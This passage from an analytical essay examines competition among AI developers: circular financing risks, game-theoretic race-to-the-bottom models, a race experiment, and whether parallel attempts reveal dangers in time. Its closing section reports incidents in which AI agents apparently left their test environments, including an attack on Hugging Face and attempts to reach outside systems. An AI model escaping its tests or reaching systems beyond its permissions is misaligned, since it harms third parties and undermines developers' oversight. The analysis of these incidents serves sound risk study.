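Suppliers have also been financing their own customers. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, guarantees $20 billion of its debt and receives $30 billion of orders from it. If the AI company fails, the chip maker could lose its investment, have to repay the lenders and lose the orders, whereas a supplier that had only sold chips would lose only the orders.

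Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarise an IMF review of 14 such deals made since 2023. Together they involved about $300 billion of investment in shares, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* warns against adding these figures because they measure different things. It also reports that about $320 billion of the debt is tied to the companies receiving the investments, which are often financially weaker than their backers.

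The argument that bubbles can be worthwhile because bankrupt telecom companies left useful cables behind is weaker when the boom is funded by debt. When shareholders supply the money, they bear the losses, and the damage may stop there. When companies and investors borrow it, lenders also lose, and investors may have to sell other assets to repay their loans. Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* describes how the IMF's view has changed. In October 2025 its chief economist thought a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because the boom relied mainly on shareholders' money. A year later the IMF was warning about debt. It cited the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money on AI investments in July 2026 and had to sell assets when its lenders demanded more security.

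Events in November 2026 showed how closely the companies' fortunes are linked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November and returned on 23 November. In early trading on 25 November, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 7%, AMD's by 8%, Anthropic's by 7% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, by almost 11%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. New tariff proposals and expected interest rate rises also worried investors that day, so Nvidia's troubles were not the only cause. Prices then recovered, and the Nasdaq index, which had been down as much as 4.5%, closed only 0.6% lower, Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reported. Lenders stayed nervous, however, and bonds CoreWeave had issued in April traded at about 72 cents on the dollar.

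A longer crash could cut off funding for many AI developers at once, including some with sound designs. Having many separate attempts would then give little protection against losing most of them.

Spillovers between markets have so far been limited and the British financial system has been resilient, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. But the Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. Financial firms also increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers, the Bank reports. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, note that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider.

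Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit borrowing in the AI sector, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to the sector and by capping how concentrated those loans can become. A cap would reduce each bank's losses if the boom ended, but it might not make banks less alike, since they could all lend up to the limit.

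## Does rivalry make each attempt less safe?

The calculations about the number of attempts assumed that a team takes as much care with ten rivals as with none. If being careful takes time, a team that fears losing may be less careful, and a new rival then makes the existing attempts more dangerous too. The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends the model.

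### A race in which caution costs speed

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

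Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected utility would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, so it does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader prevents this by reducing its safety to Δ/e, unless the gap is at least e, in which case it can choose full safety. With an enmity e of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

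Additional teams make this race more dangerous because they narrow the gap at the top, which averages μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

For larger values of μ the formula needs a correction, because safety can't exceed 1.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also considered teams that know less. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of c/(1 + (n − 1)e). Teams that don't even know their own capability all choose μ/(ne). Both safety levels are capped at 1. With μ = 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

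| Teams | e = 1, teams know nothing | e = 1, own capability only | e = 1, all capabilities | e = 0.25, own capability only | e = 0.25, all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 44.1% | 44.0% |

Hostility between teams makes the race much more dangerous. When teams are fully hostile, adding competitors also raises the risk, and so does more information about capabilities, though information matters less as the number of teams grows. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to cut corners.

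The last two columns contain exceptions. When enmity is low and teams know only their own capability, adding a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 13.0% to 10.5%. The best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can be more careful, and this outweighs the mild extra competitive pressure. With two such teams, the race also becomes slightly safer if they learn each other's capability. The percentages are a poor guide to the risk from any real technology, because the model assumes that a winner with no safety measures always causes a disaster.

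### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In this model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager considered both assumptions extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft of their article *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Their model has two competitors, and the one with the better technology is more likely to win but not certain to.

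How much rivalry encourages teams to cut safety depends on how decisive a small lead is. If two teams are level, one has a strong incentive to cut safety slightly when doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, but little incentive when it raises that chance only to 52%. Emery and colleagues found that more decisive races were at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the conditions they examined.

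Learning a rival's position can make competitors more or less careful. Those who find they are far apart feel less pressure to rush, because extra speed is unlikely to change who wins, while those who find they are close cut corners. The corner-cutting outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive, the case Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied. In less decisive races, it is usually safer for both sides to know where they stand. Emery and colleagues suggest that American leaders pressed on with the atomic bomb, despite some physicists' fears that it might ignite the atmosphere, partly because they didn't know how much progress Germany had made.

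The danger also rises when the loser's technology can cause harm, because losers tend to be the less capable teams, which take fewer safety precautions to keep up. And when overall safety depends on the sum of every team's efforts, each team is tempted to rely on the others. Both problems seem likely with AI, since a company that comes second still releases its models.

### How many rivals are worst?

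Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off in which firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

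A much simpler race works in a similar way. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's chance of causing a disaster is the fraction of its own budget that it spent on speed. Only a firm that wins safely earns anything. In equilibrium, each of n firms spends a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. The chance of disaster is 33% with two firms, 44% with five and 47% with ten, even though the industry's total budget stays the same. A single firm would have nobody to beat and would spend nothing on speed, so its risk would be zero, and most of the increase in risk comes from the first few rivals.

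Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm 50, and a 60% chance of bringing one of n equally matched firms a prize of 100. If somebody builds it, each firm's expected payoff is 60/n − 20, which is 10 with two firms, zero with three and −5 with four. All four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −20, because it can no longer win the prize and would still suffer from any disaster. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* applies this result to company leaders who warn about AI while investing billions of dollars in it.

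Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI less likely to be disastrous if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because they spend enough of the addition on safety, but more likely if it is above. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also reduce the danger, even though it would add another attempt, by encouraging private firms to be more cautious.

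The result about the number of firms depends on the assumption that they divide a fixed pool of resources. In practice, a new firm often brings its own investors' money, so the pool grows.

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about how the number of rivals affects risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that having two rivals can be the worst case. In that model, looser restrictions make a technology more powerful, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if any player passes an unknown danger point. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up power without making anybody safer. All the players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

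A single developer would be more careful than two. However, as the number of players N grows, each has less to gain from loosening its restrictions a little. If a prize is worth π times as much as avoiding the catastrophe, the pressure to loosen is proportional to

π(N − 1)/(N(N + π)).

For any π below 1, this is highest with two players. When the prize is eight times the loss, it is highest with four. In a very decisive contest, everyone chooses the loosest possible restrictions, even if winning is worth very little compared with the loss.

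This exception is only partly reassuring, because all the players in Polborn's model face the same danger point, which makes ten equally reckless teams no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. If their accidents were independent, each team would have to become much safer to make up for the extra attempts.

Teams also can't be sure how close the danger point is. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, because the physicists could have been using the wrong model. A later hydrogen bomb test produced an explosion two and a half times as large as expected because its designers made that kind of mistake, misjudging how one ingredient of the fuel would behave.

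### A loss that everyone shares

One might hope that a sufficiently terrible disaster would frighten everybody into stopping. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not. In his model, two players can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The player who comes second receives a share S of the value. The difference between leading and following is

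[(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I] − [SπV − (1 − π)D]

= (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The size of the disaster, D, does not affect the choice between leading and following. Suppose V = 100, π = 0.6, I = 10 and S = 0. If D is 500, leading is worth −150 and following −200. If D is 5,000, they are worth −1,950 and −2,000. Leading is better by 50 in both cases, so each player tries to go first.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. It runs from about 17 to 350 when D is 500, and extends to 3,350 when D is 5,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which the race makes both players worse off.

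The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a player's own choice has no effect on the chance of disaster. Suppose that waiting changes the chance of a safe outcome from π to π′. If the second player still gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes

πV − I − (π′ − π)D.

Now the size of the disaster matters a great deal. Waiting is better if it raises the chance of a safe outcome by more than ten percentage points when D is 500, or by more than one percentage point when D is 5,000.

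Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer as developers spend more time on safety research, so a delay by both players would reduce the risk. The loss cancels out only for a player who is sure that the rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and no more safely. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model decide before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing.

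A developer can also hurry because it believes it is safer than its rival. With D at 5,000, a developer who believes its AGI is one percentage point safer gains another 50 from going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees similar reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. Two developers may each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. In that case, a greater fear of disaster will make both of them go faster.

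### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them at random, each playing a company. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and if the players were level they split the points equally.

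The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose safely could expect 59 points each, while two who never chose safely could expect 6.8 each.

From the second round on, participants still made unsafe choices 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. The higher risk did not make people more careful (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations), and people who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task did not make more unsafe choices.

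The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose unsafely 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. This comparison is weak evidence that people respond to risk. South Africans made up 69% of the group but only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitudes to risk. In the 10% group, two players who always chose unsafely could also expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than if they had both chosen safely.

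The findings about rivalry are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the main hypotheses had failed. The clearest finding is that a player's odds of choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the statistical model the researchers had registered beforehand, the link was weaker and just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057).

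The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is less robust. When both players had just chosen safely, a player's odds of choosing unsafely were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were. This difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the odds were slightly higher for players who were further ahead.

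Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without one. Comparing them with people developing the same technology alone would test that more directly. The experiment also leaves out harm to others, since unsafe players risked only their own earnings.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game with two to five companies. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as the number of companies went from three to five, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings, so the models' choices are a poor guide to how companies would behave.

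### When safety helps a developer win

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down or weakens its product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise argues that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. The opposing view is that careful developers win more customers, build a better reputation and face fewer lawsuits.

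Suppose we change the Armstrong model so that customers' preference for safe products makes up for half the speed a developer loses through caution. The developer's score is then c − 0.5s instead of c − s, which has the same effect as doubling μ. In the fully hostile race where every team knows all the capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23% with two teams and from 67% to 45% with five. If customers' preference made up for all the lost speed, every team could choose full safety without falling behind.

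Developers' behaviour in 2025 gives this view some support. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Companies that cared only about speed would have had little reason to do either.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public announcement and an assessment that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, one company's carelessness could lower another's standards, much as in the racing models. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement also thought that competition kept companies from slowing down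 alone. They know the industry firsthand, but their statement doesn't measure how much safety work competition has displaced.

Firms' public support for regulation is harder to interpret. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may want industry-wide rules because these would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

Competition may do more than monopoly to encourage safeguards that protect a developer's own customers, since a monopoly's customers can't go elsewhere. But protection against a catastrophe mostly benefits people who aren't customers, which limits how much customers will reward it.

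Liability can make developers count the losses of outsiders. In Tan's model, it also falls only on the player who deploys the AGI, so the cost no longer cancels out. He proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that with two players, the deposit must be 2D for the private decision to match the social one.

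In the example with D at 500, the deposit would be 1,000. In Tan's formula, developers lose the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but under the rule he describes, anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it. If that loss is certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or 400, is enough. For a global catastrophe, either amount would be more than any company could deposit, as Tan accepts for his own figure. He argues that a smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployments, and that the method suits disasters that society would survive.

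### Sharing the winner's gains

Another way to calm a race is to make winning less valuable compared with losing. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to the Armstrong model.

The effect depends on the share τ that the winner gives away and on how the companies feel about the donations. Let d measure how bad a company considers the donations compared with a disaster, on the same scale as enmity. The clause then reduces the enmity between companies from e to

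e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose the two hostile teams that faced a 42% chance of disaster each promise to donate half of their winnings to causes both mostly like, with d = 0.2. Their enmity falls from 1 to 0.56, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, counting the value it places on the donations. The winner keeps less, but a safe outcome is more likely, and the loser now values part of what the winner does with the prize. If both teams pledge everything, the chance of disaster falls to zero and each team's expected payoff rises to 0.8.

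The clause works only if companies care about where the money goes. If they thought the donations were as bad as a disaster (d = 1), it would have no effect. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize. That is reasonable for profits, but a winner can't as easily give away half of a military advantage.

Tan considers sharing the prize directly with the rival. In his example with D at 500, the second player would have to receive almost 49% of the value to keep the first from deploying earlier than is best for society. The required share approaches one half as the disaster gets worse. Giving the second player a tenth would hardly help, because it would raise the value at which players start to race only from about 17 to 21. Small shares help more in Bova and colleagues' model because companies there can respond by choosing a safer design, while Tan's players can only choose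 whether to go first.

A company might prefer to stay out while its rivals sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They find that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and would rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. Enforcement is a bigger problem, since a company powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to obstruct the courts.

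A company with a very large lead also has a reason to refuse. It can already choose full safety and still win, so under the clause it would give up part of its profits without becoming any safer. The best time to sign is therefore before anyone knows who will be ahead.

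## Do parallel attempts reveal dangers in time?

Rivals can endanger one another by hurrying, but they can also learn from one another's accidents. Keller and Rady (2015) give an example from aviation in *Breakdowns*. Aircraft makers wanted to replace nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of starting fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

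### The argument from trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a general theory on this kind of learning. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority slows down trials to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things quickly, make mistakes and recover. He thought resilience was usually safer, because people discover many of a technology's benefits and dangers only by using it. He used the phrase "trial without error" for the demand that nobody introduce a technology until its problems have been solved.

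Preventing a known danger can also expose people to an unknown one. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead manufacturers to replace it with a less understood one.

The sociologist James Short (1990) reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* and explained Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice". Under this rule, a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, because a system whose parts never face danger can't adapt to new dangers. Wildavsky therefore opposed government rescues of large failing firms. AEI (2024), an American think tank, applied his argument to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

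Wildavsky also reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far. He pointed out that many newly discovered hazards already existed, and he credited longer lives partly to governments that actively monitored public health. He also objected that the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who made it.

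According to Short, Wildavsky made an exception and preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. By that test, people should wait for the error even when the danger is a new kind of catastrophe, which nobody can predict well. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) came closer to this problem in an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where they wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

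### What makes a failure a useful warning?

Trial and error protects people from a catastrophe only if an earlier failure meets four conditions:

- People survive it.
- They notice it.
- It tells them something about the other attempts.
- They change what they are doing soon enough.

A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partially melted down in March 1979. In a letter dated 1 April, just days later, Wildavsky (1979, *Trial Without Error*) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. The accident fits his theory, since engineers survived to study it. But it doesn't show that the first serious failure of every technology will be as mild.

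Suppose every attempt has the same flaw, which causes an average of m small failures and c catastrophes a year in each. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any small failure is c/(m + c), however many attempts there are. That is about 1% if small failures are 100 times as common as catastrophes, and 20% if they are four times as common. Wildavsky recommended that people "sample the unknown in small doses", which helps if a small dose can cause only a small accident, but a single escaped virus can start a pandemic.

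People may also fail to notice a failure, or notice it only years later. Short pointed out that injury lawsuits had not effectively deterred companies from causing harm that stays hidden for a long time. A rare fault can also go unnoticed because a team runs too few trials. If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses, a team that tries it 100 times has only a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If ten teams each try it 100 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see a failure. This is an advantage of parallel attempts, but the other teams benefit only if they hear about the failure and their systems have the same fault.

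How much we can learn about one team's system from another team's failure depends on how correlated the two systems' failures are. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the correlation is 0, learning that one is unsafe leaves the other's chance at 10%. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance rises to 55%, and if it is 1, the chance rises to 100%.

This creates a conflict within Wildavsky's theory. According to Short, Wildavsky argued that backup systems and competitive markets protect people by dividing risks, as long as each part fails independently of its backups. But teams learn little from one another's failures when those failures are independent. The more one team's accident reveals about its rivals, the less reliable those rivals are as backups.

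Even a failure that everybody notices and understands may come too late. Suppose each of several similar attempts has one small failure a year on average and a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After the first small failure, the developers need D years to remove the flaw and carry on in the meantime. With n attempts, the chance of a catastrophe before they have removed it is

1 − [m/(m + c)] × exp(−ncD).

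The first warning comes after a year on average with one attempt, and after about five weeks with ten. But if the repair takes six months and work continues in the meantime, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.5% with one attempt and 5.8% with ten, because ten teams are running the risk during the repair. If everyone stopped at the first warning, the chance would be 1% in both cases. If the ten teams kept working, they would have to finish the repair in 18 days to be as safe as the single attempt.

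### Deploy now or test first?

So far, the developers have taken the timing as given, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when competing firms would choose to find out whether their systems are safe. Two firms each have an AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. In the first of two periods, each firm can deploy its system, or test it privately and decide later whether to deploy it. Deployment reveals for certain whether a system is safe. A test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β.

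A safe system earns a total profit of 1 in each period, and the firms split that profit if both deploy at the same time. An unsafe system costs its owner L in liability, and the owner then withdraws it. If one firm deploys a safe system first and the other follows in the second period, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

The case in which both systems are safe or both are unsafe is the easiest to follow. If the two periods count equally, each firm can expect to earn:

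- ½[2(1 − λ) − λL] if both deploy at once;
- (1 + k)(1 − λ) − λL if it deploys while its rival waits;
- (1 − k)(1 − λ) if it waits while its rival deploys;
- ½[(1 − λ) − (1 − β²)λL] if both test first.

Suppose the systems have a 58% chance of being unsafe and the liability is 1. The table gives each firm's expected profit for three combinations of test quality and first-mover advantage.

| Test catches | Leader keeps | Both deploy | Deploys alone | Waits while rival deploys | Both test |
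|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.130 | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.130 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.155 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.130 | 0.071 | 0.189 | 0.106 |

In the first row, each firm earns more by deploying, whether its rival deploys or tests. So both deploy, and each earns 0.130 instead of the 0.155 it would have earned if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

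In the second row, a firm prefers to test if it expects its rival to test and to deploy if it expects its rival to deploy. Both firms testing and both deploying are equilibria, so fear that the rival will deploy can start a race that neither firm wants. With these tests, a race is possible once the leader keeps more than about 69% of the market, and certain above 75%.

In the third row, the advantage of going first is small and the tests are worse. If even one firm deployed its system, both would learn whether their systems were safe, which would raise their joint profit from 0.211 to 0.260. But the firm that deployed would earn only 0.071, while the firm that waited would earn 0.189, so neither deploys and neither finds out whether its system is safe.

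The 58% figure looks high because the liability is only one period's profit. If the liability were 100 times as large, the firms in the first row would race at a risk of about 1.3%.

The same conflict can arise when the systems are only partly alike. Choi and colleagues find that a race becomes more likely as the leader's advantage grows and as the systems become more alike. If one of two similar systems is safe, the other probably is too, so the leader expects a competitor and wants to deploy first. Similarity also usually makes free riding worse, because a rival's deployment then reveals more about a firm's own system. As the risk rises, firms first deploy too early, then too little, and finally agree that nobody should deploy in the first period. If deployment is profitable on average from the start, they all deploy immediately, which also maximizes their joint profit.

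"Too little" here means too little for the firms. Suppose a safe system also benefits consumers by 1 in each period, and an unsafe one causes damage of 10, of which the firms pay only 1. In the third row, the expected result for society is −4.1 if both firms deploy and −1.2 if both test. In this case, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public. Not deploying at all would be even better, because unsafe systems pass the tests too often.

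Sharing test results would help a lot in this example. When both systems are unsafe and each test catches 90% of unsafe systems, there is a 19% chance that at least one firm sees no problem and deploys. If the firms shared their results, they would deploy only when both tests had missed the danger, which happens 1% of the time. Society's expected result in the first row would rise from −0.26 to +0.78. Each firm's own profit from testing would also rise, from 0.155 to 0.207, so it would no longer gain by deploying while the other tested. The improvement would be smaller if the two tests tended to miss the same dangers.

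### What if nobody can withdraw the system?

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. Without that option, finding out that the system is unsafe prevents no further harm. If the firms in the first row could not withdraw it and were liable for harm in both periods, a firm that deployed alone could expect to lose 0.40, so both would test first. But if they were liable only for harm in the first period, they would race as before, and the public would bear the harm in the second.

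This assumption also affects the remedies. Choi and colleagues find that a suitable level of liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but that each firm may still gain from going first. They therefore suggest reducing the leader's advantage, for example through public support for open models, which give customers cheaper alternatives. But developers can't withdraw open models that people have already downloaded, so the policy could slow the race but make mistakes harder to correct.

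Even a system that its developer controls can be hard to withdraw. Choi and colleagues see an advantage in deploying first, because customers may build AI into their work and find it costly to switch. Those same customers would resist if the developer had to shut the system down.

### Learning from other people's breakdowns

The temptation to let others go first can become stronger with more than two users. Keller and Rady model several users who can each choose between a familiar machine and a new one, and who can all see one another's choices and breakdowns. The new machine is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. In the simplest version, a good one never breaks down, so the first breakdown proves that it is bad and everyone abandons it. Until then, each day without a breakdown makes the users more confident that it is good.

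If r is the rate at which users discount future costs, s the annual cost of the familiar machine, h the cost of a breakdown and λ the annual breakdown rate of a bad machine, N users who share all costs should try the new machine as long as the chance that it is bad is below

(r + Nλ)s / [(rh + Ns)λ].

Suppose a bad machine breaks down once every two years on average, a breakdown costs ten times as much as a year with the familiar machine, and users discount the future at 10% a year. A single user should then try the new machine if the chance that it is bad is below 60%. For ten users who share costs, the limit is 93%, because all ten learn from one breakdown and each pays a tenth of its cost.

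Under Keller and Rady's formula, ten users who decide separately will all use the new machine fully only if the chance that it is bad is below 22%. Above that, each holds back to some extent, hoping to learn from the others. But they still run some experiments at risks that would stop a single user. A user who tries the machine and sees no breakdown makes the others more willing to try it, and then learns from their experience.

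The case for more experiments depends on a breakdown harming only one user. If a breakdown instead harms each of the ten users as much as it would have harmed one, the limit for the cooperating group falls from 93% to 51%, below the limit for a single user. Ten machines still reveal the danger sooner, but they do so through an earlier breakdown that harms everyone.

The model also assumes that everyone learns of a breakdown at once. Airlines and passengers can hardly overlook a fire on an aircraft, but a software company may be the only one to know that its system has failed.

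### Does waiting teach anything?

Whether people should adopt a dangerous technology slowly depends on how they learn about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply as time passes. In their model, a new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant rate, whether many industries use the technology or none. When it arrives, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

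Each year without a disaster therefore makes a future one seem less likely. If people initially see a 30% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one lower their estimate to about 14%. The best policy is usually to start with the least dangerous industries and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage a technology can do grows with its capabilities, so a more productive technology can call for slower adoption. Suppose an industry can produce 1 unit a year with the old technology or 1.5 with the new one. After a disaster, continuing to use the new technology would do 3 units of damage a year, rising as the technology improves, and there is a 50% chance that the industry can't switch back. With a discount rate of 5%, no growth in the old technology and 2% annual growth in the new one, the industry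 should adopt the new technology if the chance that a disaster is coming is below 14%. If the new technology grows by 4% a year, that limit falls to 6%.

Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt too quickly, and may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They show that taxes set separately for each industry could correct both problems. If the government can't tax industries separately, it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

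Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover a technology's harm only by using it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harmful technology's danger in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so the danger stays undiscovered if nobody does.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. At a 30% chance of harm, adopting it for one period has an expected value of −0.2. But if people can reverse the decision, they should still adopt it everywhere, because they will continue in the second period only if it has proved harmless. The second period therefore adds an expected 0.7, for a total of 0.5. If they can't reverse the decision, they should not adopt it at all.

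If a technology has a 20% chance of causing harm, adopting it everywhere is best if people can reverse the decision. If they can't, they should start with about two-thirds of the economy. This gives them a good chance of discovering the danger while the other third can still avoid it.

Both models are used to find the policy that is best for society as a whole, and neither includes competing developers. For parallel attempts, their results suggest that additional users are most valuable when only real use reveals the danger and people can still reverse the decision. If laboratory tests can reveal the same danger, extra deployments add risk but little information. In Gans's reversible case, the first period's damage is an ordinary loss that later benefits can outweigh, so the case doesn't apply to catastrophes.

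### When AI agents leave their tests

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly met the conditions for a useful warning, because by Amodei's account it did little economic damage, and its victim was outside OpenAI. If an agent tried to reach an outside system and failed, the only traces might be in its developer's records, where rivals would never see them.

How much other developers can learn from an incident depends on its cause. They learn little about their own systems from a mistake in one company's test equipment, but much more from a weakness in an evaluator's methods or a tendency that similar training gives to many models. Some of the 2026 incidents involved the same outside evaluator, so its other clients had good reason to search their own records. If such a search finds older cases, the number of known incidents rises even though the agents have not become more dangerous.

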